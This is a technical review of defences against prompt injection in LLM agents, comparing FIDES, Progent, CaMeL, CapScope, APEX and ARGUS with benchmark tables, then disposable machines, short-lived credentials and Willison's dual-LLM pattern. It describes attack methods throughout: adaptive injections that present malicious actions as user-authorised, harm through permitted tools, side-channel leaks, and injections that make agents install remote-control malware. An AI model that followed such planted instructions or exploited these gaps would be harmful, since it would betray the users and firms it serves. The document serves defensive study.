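| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with the rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The average over the four suites is 84% for the ordinary agent, 42% for the same agent under the rules and 50% for FIDES. GPT-4o often confused the variables or failed to use them. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the rules grew from 8 to 16 points. But a better model won't recover all of the loss, because FIDES deliberately blocks some tasks, such as the many banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and do what it says.

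### Tests with adaptive attackers

To get past a monitor, an attacker has to corrupt the policy or do the damage with permitted calls.

Shi and colleagues tried to corrupt Progent's policy by planting text meant to make the rule-writing model permit the attacker's tools, and they approved every change the model proposed. They also used an automated attack program. Attack success rose only slightly, and Narisetty and colleagues put the range at roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

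Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that served as both the agent and the rule writer. Their adaptive injection presented the malicious action as a routine step that the user had already authorised. They averaged the figures over three runs.

| AgentDojo suite | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
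| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The 2.6% is weak evidence because an adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to follow the injection. They did not try the adaptive injection on an undefended agent, which would have shown how much of the drop was due to the wording and how much to Progent. They used one hand-written template and the first eight user tasks in each suite, and they did not test an attack that uses only permitted tools. The Workspace suite adds nothing to the comparison because the small model did not follow its injections even without a defence.

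Progent also reduced utility under the standard attack in this setting, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

*AutoDojo* provides a stronger test by rewriting the injections. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but the rewritten injections got through all of them except Progent. Against the classifier PIGuard, for example, attack success rose from zero to 28.0%. This is the best evidence so far that checking actions is harder to beat than checking text. However, the attacker in *AutoDojo* does not know which defence is running, so it cannot look for gaps in Progent's rules.

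CaMeL did less well in a comparison by *APEX* (2026), which presents a rival defence. On a subset of ASB, an automated attack that optimises its injections raised the success rate against CaMeL from 10.75% to 26.25%. Without a defence, the rate rose from 41.00% to 86.25%, so CaMeL still stopped most attacks. ASB places the attacker's tools among the legitimate ones, and Shi and colleagues traced most of Progent's failures there to attack tools that looked relevant to the task. If a planner picks such a tool at the start, the attacker's action becomes part of the plan, which may explain some of CaMeL's failures too.

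*APEX* also reran the fixed AgentDojo attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model. Attacks succeeded 17.01% of the time with no defence, 0.64% with Progent and 1.11% with CaMeL. These rates correspond to about 107, 4 and 7 of the 629 cases, and the difference between 4 and 7 is too small to rank the two defences.

### Authority held outside the conversation

Coding agents often split a job between sub-agents, and a single policy for the whole job has to permit everything any of them needs. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, give the example of an agent fixing a failing test, where one sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. If the test output contains an injection, the sub-agent running the tests reads it. Under a shared policy, that sub-agent can also edit source code, because the other one needs permission to make the repair.

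CapScope gives each sub-agent its own permissions and stores them outside any model's context. Before the agent opens any files, a model uses the user's request and the names of the project's files to predict what the task will need. Ordinary code turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions, and each sub-agent gets a subset of the permissions within that limit. For example, the test runner can only read files and run tests, so its request to change the source code fails even if a prompt injection has fully compromised it.

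Bouras and colleagues ran five small Python repairs with injections in five places, three times each, under four policies.

| Policy | Runs in which the attack worked | Successful repairs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of dangerous actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

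The fixed list barely helped because the attacks used ordinary project actions, such as changing a file or running a local script. The fairest comparison is with the policy written for the task. CapScope reduced successful attacks from 33 under that policy to 3, with no further loss of repairs. The model still requested the attacker's action in 34 runs under CapScope, so the improvement came from the limits rather than a more careful model. Repeated attempts after a refusal probably took up much of the extra time.

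All three successful attacks came through a project instruction file that the coordinating agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues say an attack can still succeed if a sub-agent gets broader permissions than it needs, or if the injection influences how the coordinator describes a subtask and therefore which permissions the sub-agent receives. The attacks were not adapted to CapScope, and all the runs used one inexpensive model. CapScope checks only the command that starts a program, so a permitted test command can run malicious code from the project. Bouras and colleagues therefore say the agent also needs a sandbox.

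*APEX* also fixes its policy before the agent reads untrusted text, but the policy describes acceptable results instead of a sequence of steps. Its "contract" lists the permitted actions and how the agent may arrive at each argument. For a payment to the cheapest supplier, the contract might require the account number to come from the row with the lowest quote. When the agent proposes the payment, the monitor recomputes the account number from its own record of the tool results and blocks the call if the numbers differ.

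*APEX* adds decoys as a second check. It replaces parts of the untrusted content with random tokens that would not appear in an action if the agent used the data legitimately. If a token appears in a proposed call, the agent must have used information that the task gave it no reason to use.

No attack succeeded on five of the six benchmarks that *APEX* used, and 0.56% of attacks succeeded on the sixth. Without an attack, the defended agent completed 86.6% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 88.7% for the undefended agent. Three adaptive attacks also failed, but they were existing methods, not attacks designed around the contract and the decoys. An attack designed that way could target the choice a model still has to make when several values would satisfy the contract.

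### Harm through permitted actions

A monitor cannot stop an attack that uses only what the policy allows. If the employee asks the assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice, the policy has to permit a payment. The amount and the account number come from the invoice, which an attacker may have altered.

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 320 attacks. Each user request leaves out details that the agent has to find for itself, and each injection is written to fit the surrounding material. A GPT-4o-mini agent with no defence carried out 28.8% of the attacks. Restricting it to tools that the request seemed to need lowered the rate to 8.8%, but also reduced the share of tasks it completed when not under attack from 92.5% to 65.0%.

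A policy can also restrict the arguments an agent passes to its tools. Progent, for example, can limit payments to known accounts, so a firm with its suppliers' bank details on file can refuse to pay anyone else. This blocks payment to an attacker's account however the false invoice is worded. It doesn't protect payments to a new supplier, because the firm still has to get that supplier's details from a source that could itself be false.

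ARGUS, the defence that Weng and colleagues propose, divides incoming text into benign and anomalous passages, traces each argument back to the passages that support it, and blocks an action that the benign passages don't justify. It reduced the attack success rate to 3.8%, and agents completed 87.5% of tasks when not under attack. Attackers with full knowledge of the defence raised the success rate to 5.9% overall, and to 15.0% for injections in messages between agents.

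But language models make all of these judgements. When Weng and colleagues removed the component that labels passages, attack success rose back to 25.0%, close to the undefended rate. ARGUS therefore depends largely on recognising suspicious text, and its results are better evidence about filtering than about containment. When the task lets outside text decide the action, a fixed rule may have nothing firm to check the action against.

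The user's wording also affects the risk. *AutoDojo* divides requests into those that specify the action and its details, those that leave the details to be looked up, and those that leave the action itself open. Attacks succeeded far more often in the last group. It is easy to write a rule for "Email this summary to my manager", but a request like "Deal with whatever the suppliers need" can leave room for an attacker to supply the action.

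### False data and side channels

An injection can do harm without changing any tool calls. The planted passage might make the assistant falsely report that a supplier has raised its prices, and the employee might then cancel an order. Every design in this section would let the false summary through. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an injected email could make FIDES return an empty summary, and attacks that affect only text are explicitly outside CaMeL's scope.

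The supplier could have lied about its own prices without any injection, and the employee would have been just as badly informed. But an injection in one supplier's email can also change what the assistant reports about another's. Having the assistant read each email separately would prevent most of that, and a summary that links each price to its source would at least let the employee check.

Data can also leak through the pattern of an agent's actions. For example, an assistant might look up a public web page only if a contract is worth more than a million pounds. The request contains no confidential text, but its arrival tells whoever runs the website something about the contract. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working leaks against their own system, one through an indirect dependency and one through an error that the attacker triggers.

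FIDES has the same gap. Costa and colleagues prove that it blocks direct flows of secret data, but state that it does not block inferences from which tools the agent calls or when. Closing the gap would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read something confidential, which they judge too restrictive for practical use. They are probably right for most firms, because stealing a contract at one bit per action would be slow, although a single bit could reveal whether a takeover is going ahead.

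### Wrong labels

CaMeL and FIDES rely on data being labelled correctly at the start. Both normally treat the user's message as trusted, so they would miss an injection in pasted text or from a "Summarize with AI" button. Narisetty and colleagues add that FIDES, in its deployed form, treats data with a missing label as trusted, so a developer's oversight can create an unnoticed vulnerability.

Costa and colleagues did not face this problem in their experiment because they marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The labels therefore matched the attacks perfectly, which no firm could arrange in advance. Their result of zero successful attacks shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but the experiment did not test how often real labels would be right.

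A firm could treat everything as untrusted unless it has a reason not to, such as a sender's address that a mail server has authenticated or a system-generated timestamp that an attacker cannot alter. This is the safer default, but it can stop an agent from completing a task. In one AgentDojo task, FIDES failed to return a password reset link because it could not tell trusted senders from untrusted ones.

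### Policies written by a model

Some defences have one language model write the rules that protect another. The usual safeguard is to have it write the first policy before any attacker's text can reach it, as in Progent, CapScope and *APEX*. The model can still misjudge the task, but instructions in an unopened email, for example, can't influence that first policy.

The model can also make ordinary mistakes when it writes a policy. A policy that is too narrow blocks legitimate work. In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the model had not foreseen that the agent would need to edit the source code. The model can also make the policy too broad, which lets an attacker do more. When Shi and colleagues tried different models as Progent's rule writer, the attack success rate stayed below 5% with all of them and was 1% with the best. A firm can also write its own permanent rules, such as a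 ban on emailing contracts outside the company, and Progent applies these before any rules the model writes.

Progent is weaker when permissions are updated during a task. Its solver reliably detects an attempt to add permissions, but whoever approves the change has to judge whether it is legitimate.

### Approval prompts

Many of these systems ask the user to decide when their rules don't settle whether to allow an action. Progent can ask before it expands a policy, CapScope can ask for a single extra permission, and CaMeL can ask the user to confirm an action that depends on untrusted data. Each request makes the defence depend again on a person spotting the attack.

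Manual approval reduced the success rate of attacks against Progent on AgentDojo to zero. But Shi and colleagues assumed a user with strong security awareness, who would never allow unrestricted payments and would reject any malicious address. An employee who sees a request to email an unfamiliar address at a supplier may not know whether it is malicious. Costa and colleagues warn that people who face frequent approval requests start approving them without thinking, as do Narisetty and colleagues. Neither group measured this, and Bouras and colleagues switched approvals off for their experiment.

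Two of Progent's results lessen the worry that users will approve policy updates without reading them. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the prompts could be rare enough for people to read. Attack success was also only 1.0% when the software approved every update, as a user who never read the prompts might. However, this protection came partly from the rule-writing model, which usually did not propose the updates the attacker wanted. A better attack on that model would leave such a user with much less protection.

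Approval probably works best for a few actions that are hard to reverse, with a request that shows the exact value and where it came from. For example, "Pay £8,400 to a new account number found in this morning's email" gives the employee details to check that are missing from "Allow the assistant to use the payment tool?"

### Lost utility

Published utility figures depend heavily on the tasks tested. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after starting. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in. Both gaps make strict defences look better than they are. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in common benchmarks.

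Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that each require replanning and include at least one helpful instruction. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. CaMeL lost much of its utility because it depends on its initial plan. Progent's utility fell sharply because the model that writes its rules struggled to set accurate permissions for a larger collection of tools. Li and colleagues judged that none of the nine defences they compared on GPT-4o was good enough for real use.

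Results for the same defence can also differ widely between tests. Shi and colleagues report that Progent preserved utility on ASB. But when *APEX* ran Progent on part of that benchmark with a different model, the share of tasks completed when no attack was present fell from 88.2% to 52.9%, and 14.3% of attacks still succeeded. On AgentDojo, *APEX* measured Progent's utility at 87.6%, a point below the undefended agent's.

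How much a firm loses under a strict policy therefore depends on what it asks the agent to do. The weekly summary has predictable steps, so the policy would hardly affect it. Following a supplier's onboarding checklist is much harder to allow for, because nobody can write the permissions before reading the checklist. *APEX* cannot fully express such tasks in advance. It proposes that the user state who may give the agent instructions and which actions those instructions can authorise, and approve any change to those limits.

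## How much short-lived machines and credentials help

When a firm cannot write tight permissions for a task, it can still limit how long a compromise lasts. This idea is much older than language models. Security engineers have long assumed that some intruders will get into a server unnoticed, so they have looked for ways to evict intruders without detecting them first.

### Rebuilding servers on a schedule

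Proactive recovery means restoring a machine to a known good state at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has noticed an intrusion. *Economics of Resilient Cloud Services* (Wagner and Sood, 2016) applies one version, Self-Cleansing Intrusion Tolerance (SCIT), to rented cloud servers. SCIT starts a new server from a clean image (a stored copy of the operating system and application). The new server takes over, and SCIT shuts down the old one along with anything an intruder installed on it.

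Rotation would also destroy users' work, so developers have to move login sessions, uploaded files and other data to a separate database or file store. Any changes an intruder has made to that data survive every rotation. Rotation costs money too, because each new server has to start before the old one stops. For servers that take three minutes to start, Wagner and Sood estimate that a ten-minute rotation adds 27 minutes of paid machine time to each hour of service.

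*About being the Tortoise or the Hare?* (Kratzke, 2018) measured how quickly cloud providers can replace a virtual machine in a demonstration online shop by adding a new one and then deleting an old one. The median time was 81 seconds on Amazon's cloud, 126 seconds on a private cloud, 175 seconds on Google's and 600 seconds on Microsoft's. *Don't Wait to be Breached!* (Torkura, Meinel and Kratzke, 2019) compares these times with the median of 99 days that intruders went undetected in 2016, and concludes that regular rebuilding would cut that period to minutes.

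Neither paper includes a staged attack, and the conclusion holds only for small systems. Torkura and colleagues give the example of 432 machines that the software rebuilds one at a time, at ten minutes each. An intruder could keep a given machine for up to 72 hours if the software takes the machines in turn, which is still far less than 99 days. The intruder might keep it longer if the software picks machines at random, as Torkura and colleagues propose.

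### What a time limit can stop

Suppose the software resets a machine every $R$ minutes, an attacker compromises it at a random moment, and the attack needs $a$ minutes, where $a$ is less than $R$. The attack finishes only if the compromise happens in the first $R - a$ minutes of the cycle. The share of attacks that finish is therefore

$$\frac{R-a}{R} = 1 - \frac{a}{R}$$

An attack that needs longer than $R$ never finishes. With a reset every 60 minutes, a 45-minute attack finishes 25% of the time and a ten-second attack 99.7% of the time. The table gives the share of attacks that finish at other intervals.

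| Time the attack needs | Reset every 8 hours | Every 60 minutes | Every 15 minutes | Every minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 99.97% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| 5 minutes | 99.0% | 91.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 45 minutes | 90.6% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 hours | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To bring the ten-second attack down to 25%, a firm would have to reset the machine about every 13 seconds, much faster than any of the rebuilds Kratzke measured. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) describes the same difficulty for defences that keep changing a system's configuration. The changes often have to happen within seconds to outpace an attacker, and people cannot reconfigure systems that fast.

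Resets work better against harm that builds up over time. An intruder who wants to keep reading new emails has access for $R/2$ on average, so resetting four times as often cuts the average number they read to roughly a quarter.

The formula assumes that the attacker arrives at a random moment. An attacker who knows the schedule can arrive just after a reset and finish any attack shorter than $R$. A defender can prevent this by making the resets unpredictable. If a reset is equally likely at every moment, with an average gap of $R$, the share of attacks that finish is $e^{-a/R}$ no matter when the attacker arrives. For the 45-minute attack and an average gap of an hour, that is 47%, compared with 25% for a fixed schedule the attacker doesn't know and 100% for one the attacker does. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026) similarly warns that when a system switches between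 configurations, an observable schedule can reveal which one is active.

The formula also treats the attack's duration as fixed. Wagner and Sood cite an attack that took about 200 seconds to gain control of a server, and argue that a 90-second rotation would stop it completely. But the attack has to overcome a defence that places programs at random locations in memory. If it does so by guessing, a lucky attacker could finish within 90 seconds.

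### Resetting on suspicion

A system could also reset a machine when it appears to be compromised. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) presents TOLERANCE, which protects a service that runs as several identical copies on separate machines. For each copy, a controller uses alerts from an intrusion detector to estimate the probability that the copy is compromised, and rebuilds it when that probability passes a threshold.

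Hammar and Stadler ran ten types of intrusion against an emulated network and compared TOLERANCE with recovery on a fixed schedule. The table gives the results for a service that started with three copies. Availability is the share of time when few enough copies were compromised or crashed for the service to give correct answers.

| Strategy | Longest gap between recoveries | Mean time from compromise to recovery | Availability |
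|---|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | 15 minutes | 1.43 minutes | 99% |
| Fixed schedule | 15 minutes | 6.06 minutes | 97% |
| TOLERANCE | 25 minutes | 1.43 minutes | 99% |
| Fixed schedule | 25 minutes | 8.64 minutes | 93% |

Availability was 8% with no recovery, so even the plain schedule greatly improved it. Compared with the schedule, TOLERANCE cut the time to recovery by about three quarters or more, though with the 15-minute limit it spent somewhat more time on recoveries.

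Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that these gains depend on the detector's accuracy, and that an attacker could send false alerts to trigger needless rebuilds. Their intruders scanned the network, guessed passwords and exploited known flaws, all of which tend to set off alerts. If the office assistant emails a contract to a stranger, it uses the same tool and account as for legitimate mail, so a detector may not flag it. Resetting on suspicion therefore shares the main weakness of input filtering. TOLERANCE partly makes up for this by setting a maximum time between recoveries, so a compromise that the detector misses still ends.

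### One tool call can do the harm

Agents work quickly, and many attacks on them take very little time. To steal the contracts, the office assistant has to open a folder and send an email, which might take ten seconds. An attacker could exploit EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, by sending a single email.

The firm cannot solve this by choosing a very short limit, because the machine has to last as long as the employee's task. If the weekly summary takes five minutes, a ten-second theft that begins at a random point during it finishes 97% of the time. The theft usually needs fewer tool calls than the legitimate work, so any limit long enough for the work almost always gives the attacker enough time too.

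This is a serious objection to relying on short lifetimes, because attackers mostly attempt quick theft. Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and found that stealing data was the most common goal. Many of the 36 were researchers' demonstrations, so the proportions may differ in real attacks.

*Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's guide for security teams, published by Sophos, gives the lowest severity to injections that end with the session. That ranking makes sense when comparing them with injections that return in every later session, but it is a poor measure of the damage from one attack.

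### Disposable machines in current products

Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts agents through Bedrock AgentCore. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, each session gets its own microVM, a small virtual machine with separate memory and files. When the session stops, AWS destroys the microVM and clears its memory so that one user's data cannot leak into another user's session. AWS relies on the customer's software to track which session belongs to which user. If that software gave two users the same session identifier, they would share a microVM.

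By default, AWS stops a microVM after 15 minutes without activity or eight hours in total. Customers can lower both limits to 60 seconds, according to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*. Any new request restarts the idle timer, but the timer for the total limit never restarts. The limits exist mainly to save resources. AWS suggests two to four hours in total for an interactive chat and 15 minutes for a demonstration, for reasons of cost and responsiveness rather than stopping intruders.

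What AWS calls a session can outlast the machine it runs on. If the user returns to the same session, AWS starts a new microVM for it, and what the agent finds there depends on where it saved its work. Customers can add storage that belongs to one session. AWS's *Persist session state across stop/resume with a filesystem configuration (Preview)* gives the conditions under which AWS deletes that storage. Customers can also attach their own file systems, which AWS describes as shared across sessions and agents.

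| Where the agent saves something | After AWS stops the machine |
|---|---|
| The microVM's memory and ordinary disk | Lost |
| Optional session storage | Kept for the same session until 14 days pass without use or the customer updates the agent's version |
| An attached file system | Kept, and open to other sessions and agents |
| AgentCore Memory, a separate service for conversations and learned preferences | Kept beyond the session |

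By default, a program that an attacker installed on the microVM disappears when the machine stops. If the customer has turned on session storage and the program was saved there, it remains on the disk when the user returns and could run again if the agent opens it.

Providers have been making agents' environments last longer, because customers want agents to continue earlier work. AWS introduced session storage in March 2026. In August it added a second type of machine, and *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* (Tarre, 2026) reports that several agents can share a session on it for up to 14 days. By the formula, a reset every 14 days would let a 45-minute attack finish 99.8% of the time. Microsoft's hosted agents also get a separate virtual machine for each session, but InfoQ (2026) reports that they keep a persistent home directory and automatically restore their state after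 an idle period or restart.

These machines are still useful for separating users from each other, and an agent from the rest of a firm's computers. McKerchar advises firms to prefer cloud environments such as Claude Code on the web and Codex web to sandboxes on an employee's computer, because the cloud environments separate files and running programs more strongly and need less configuration.

### Rotating AI workloads

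*ADA* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies scheduled rotation directly to AI systems. ADA, short for Adaptive Defense Agent, works with Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers, which it groups into pods. ADA deletes each pod at a set interval, or when monitoring software detects something unusual, and starts a new one from the original image. The new pod has clean memory, empty temporary storage and a different network address.

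Sheriff and colleagues present no experiments. They propose measurements, including the time it takes to evict an intruder and the effect on service, and leave a formal model of the security benefit to future work. They also concede that ADA may not stop a "smash and grab" attack and would only clean up afterwards. ADA best suits services that store nothing between requests, whereas many agents keep data between them.

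The paper lists prompt injection among the attacks that ADA covers, reasoning that ADA can change an agent's runtime environment for each session. But it doesn't explain how this would stop an injection. A new network address may confuse an intruder who was connected to the old one, but it doesn't affect how a model responds to a planted email it has just read.

Brodt and colleagues are more cautious. They use ADA as their example of "memory resetting", which they class as remediation because it shortens a compromise without preventing the injection or its exploitation. They rate the installation effort as high, and also the harm to usability, since frequent resets interrupt users' work. They rate maintenance effort as low because a reset works the same way whatever the attack's wording, whereas filters need updating as attackers find new wording.

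The name "memory resetting" is somewhat misleading, because ADA clears the machine's working memory but by default leaves persistent storage unchanged. If the office assistant's notes are in that storage, the false payment details will still be there after every rotation.

### When an agent installs malware

Disposal helps most when an injection leads to ordinary malware. Brodt and colleagues describe two such demonstrations by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, one against Claude Computer Use, which lets Anthropic's model operate a computer, and one against the coding agent Devin. In each case the agent visited a web page containing an injection, which led it to run a program the attacker had chosen. The program then connected to a server that the attacker controlled. In the Devin case the program was Sliver, a tool for controlling computers remotely.

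From that point the attacker no longer needed the model. Brodt and colleagues note that the remote connection and the foothold on the machine both operated outside the prompt, so clearing the conversation would have removed neither. Checks on the agent's later tool calls would also miss the malware's actions, because they do not go through the agent.

Deleting the machine removes the malware. A program like Sliver might run for months on an employee's laptop before anyone found it, but on a microVM with AWS's default settings it would last at most eight hours. It might avoid the 15-minute idle limit, because the software on the machine can report that it is still busy, but it could not extend the eight-hour limit.

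Eight hours is long enough for an attacker to search the machine for credentials or try to reach other computers on the firm's network. The benefit of a short lifetime therefore depends on how little the machine holds and how few other systems it can contact. An attacker may find nothing useful on a machine that contains only a copy of one project and can reach only the sites the project needs. But if the machine has a password to the firm's main database, the attacker can copy the password in the first minute and keep it after the machine is gone.

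### Short-lived credentials

Software often identifies itself to a service with a token, a string of characters presented instead of a password. Whoever issues the token can limit what it permits and how long it works. For the weekly summary, the firm might give the office assistant a token that lets it read only this week's emails and expires after ten minutes.

An attacker who steals an ordinary token can use it from their own computer until it expires, even if the agent's machine has been deleted. If they steal the ten-minute token at a random moment, they have five minutes left on average. A program could copy the week's emails in that time, but it could not read next week's or open the contracts. A stolen password with full access to the account might let the attacker read all of these for months.

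Expiry works only if the attacker cannot renew the token. Agents often run for longer than a token lasts, so some software has to request new ones, usually with a longer-lived credential. If that credential is on the agent's machine, the attacker can take it instead. Replacing the machine doesn't fix this unless the firm also changes the credentials. Sheriff and colleagues therefore recommend changing secrets on the same schedule as pods are replaced.

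A firm can keep long-lived credentials off the machine altogether. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that one healthcare company first kept its agents' credentials in a settings file that loaded whenever the machine's command line started. The company later used a file with restricted permissions, and it plans to move the credentials to a proxy, a separate program that adds them to the agents' requests.

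McKerchar recommends the same separation but warns that if the agent still writes the full request, an injection could make it address the request to the attacker's server. A proxy that doesn't check the destination would then attach the credential and send it there. In McKerchar's stricter version, the agent can only choose from a fixed list of operations, and a separate broker program writes each request and sends it to a fixed address. This blocks the theft, but someone has to define every operation in advance.

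Even then, a hijacked agent can misuse a credential without stealing it, as when the office assistant emails the contracts from the employee's account. McKerchar similarly argues that sandboxes don't protect against misuse of the access an agent needs for its work.

A token issued for one task can help, mainly by limiting what the agent can do. McKerchar describes a login standard in which the user approves a request on another device and the broker receives a short-lived token for that one transaction. If the employee approves a payment of £8,400 to a particular supplier, a hijacked agent cannot use the token to pay someone else. If the token instead allowed any payment for 60 seconds, the agent could still pay an attacker, because that takes only one call. Narrow permissions therefore matter more than early expiry for a hijacked agent, but someone still has to decide which permissions to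 issue, as with rules on individual tool calls.

### Compromising the new machine

A rebuilt machine usually has the same weakness as the one it replaced, an objection Torkura and colleagues raise to their own proposal. An attacker who loses a server can rerun the attack from a script and regain access within seconds. With an hourly reset, that attacker has almost the full hour each time, so a 45-minute attack will finish in the first full cycle. Against this attacker, the reset stops only attacks that need more than an hour of uninterrupted access.

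Their remedy is to change the application as well as the machine. In a test on a demonstration application, they automatically converted three of its four services to other programming languages. In the service that receives all outside requests, a scanner found 24 weaknesses in the application after conversion, down from 94, and 6 in the container image, down from 696. But the images of the other two converted services had more weaknesses than before. An attack script written for the old version would probably fail on the new one, although an attacker could look for new weaknesses.

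An agent is vulnerable because its model tends to follow instructions planted in the text it reads, and every new machine runs the same model. Switching models between sessions would stop some injections, but others, like those in Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark, work on several models.

Reinfection can also be easier with agents than with servers, because the attacker may not have to do anything. If the planted email is still in the employee's inbox, it can compromise any new session that fetches it. Restarting can therefore give the attacker extra chances. If the model follows the email 1% of the time and the assistant reads it in a new session on each of 20 working days, the chance of at least one success would be 18% if the attempts were independent. The true chance is probably lower, because the email and model are the same each time.

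How much a new machine helps depends on where the injection came from. A coding agent that picked up malware from an obscure web page will probably not visit that page in its next task, so a new machine is likely to stay clean. An agent that works on the same code project every day will keep reading a poisoned file there until someone removes it. Replacing the machine still removes the malware each time, but operators also have to search for the source.

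Frequent resets can make that search harder. Sheriff and colleagues warn that rapid rotation may wipe out an intruder before anyone notices, and that the intruder may then return on the next machine. Kratzke adds that an attacker can delete logs even in a very short time. A firm that uses disposable machines therefore needs to send its logs, including a record of what each session read, to a separate system that the agent cannot alter. It can also keep a copy of the old machine, which Wagner and Sood consider easier to investigate than a server still in use.

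## Discarding untrusted text within a task

A planted email stays in the agent's context window even if the agent gets a new machine, and the model reads it again before every action until the task ends. Some designs delete untrusted text once the agent has taken what it needs from it, while others never show it to the model that controls the tools.

### Repeated exposure

If the office assistant fetches the planted email in its first call and then makes eight more decisions, the model rereads the email for each decision, so the attacker gets eight attempts from one email. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes such attacks, in which text from an early tool call influences an action several steps later.

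Suppose the model has a 10% chance of following the email at each decision. If the chances are independent, the formula for retries gives a success rate of

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^8 \approx 0.57$$

If the software deleted the email after one decision, the probability would be 10%.

The chances of an injection working at each decision are probably not independent, as with an email that the assistant rereads in each new session. At one extreme, a tenth of injections might work at every decision and the rest at none. The success rate would then be 10% however long the email stayed in the prompt, and deleting it after the first decision would gain nothing. The prompt also includes the model's earlier actions, so a model that has ignored the email three times may keep ignoring it. But the chance could also rise later in the task, since an instruction to attach a contract may have no effect while the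 assistant is reading mail, then work when it drafts a reply.

In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in undefended agents on AgentDojo. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the agent first encountered the injection in round one, 15.4% in round two, 5.9% in round three and never in round four. The table arranges these and their other results by the number of calls the agent still had to make.

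| Tool calls in the task | Three calls left | Two calls left | One call left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | 15.9% | 0% |
| 3 | – | 40.3% | 35.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 60.5% | 15.4% | 5.9% | 0% |

The zeros mean little, because an attack usually needs at least one more tool call after the agent reads the injection. If the task lengths count the calls the agents actually made, the zeros follow almost by definition. Having fewer calls left also makes an attack that takes several steps harder to complete, whether or not rereading matters.

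A constant risk each time the text is reread doesn't fit the other figures well. In the four-call tasks, a 5.9% risk per call would give about 11% with two calls left and 17% with three, far below the 60.5% that Wen and colleagues measured. In the three-call tasks, a 35.0% risk per call would give 58% with two calls left, above the measured 40.3%.

Part of the pattern may come from the choice of tasks. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, attacks succeeded 57.1% of the time in the Slack suite and 13.6% in Travel. If injections tend to appear early in Slack tasks, those tasks would raise the success rates for early injections even if rereading had no effect. Wen and colleagues also don't report when each agent obeyed. If most obeyed at the next decision, it made little difference that the text remained in the context window long afterwards.

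A direct test would run the same task with the same injection many times and, in half of the runs, delete the injected text after one decision. Without that comparison, the results show that early injections were more dangerous, but not how much of the danger came from repeated exposure.

### Willison's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

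As in FIDES, the privileged model handles untrusted text only by name. If the employee asks for a summary of the latest supplier email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as VAR2 and displays it to the employee. The privileged model receives only the names VAR1 and VAR2, not the text of the email or the summary.

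Quarantining the model that reads the email limits both the lifetime and the reach of a compromise. The limit on reach probably matters more, because a single decision is enough to send the contracts. The quarantined model cannot send anything, even if it follows every instruction in the email.

Willison lets the quarantined model's answer pass directly to the other model only if it is a choice from a fixed set of categories, which the controller can check. He treats any other output as contaminated, even after it has passed through a chain of models, because an injection can make a model repeat it in its answer.

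Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary could also persuade the employee to copy private data into an attacker's website. Google DeepMind's CaMeL later addressed a flaw in the design, and in 2025 Willison added a note recommending CaMeL as a much more developed version.

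### From two models to general patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a general rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six ways to build agents that follow the rule, including Willison's design and the kind of program that CaMeL runs.

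The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model and restricts what that model may return. To check forty supplier emails for price changes, for example, forty models could each answer only whether their email announces one. An email planted by an attacker could falsify the answer about itself, but it couldn't affect the other 39 answers. If all forty emails were in one prompt, a single injection could affect the whole result.

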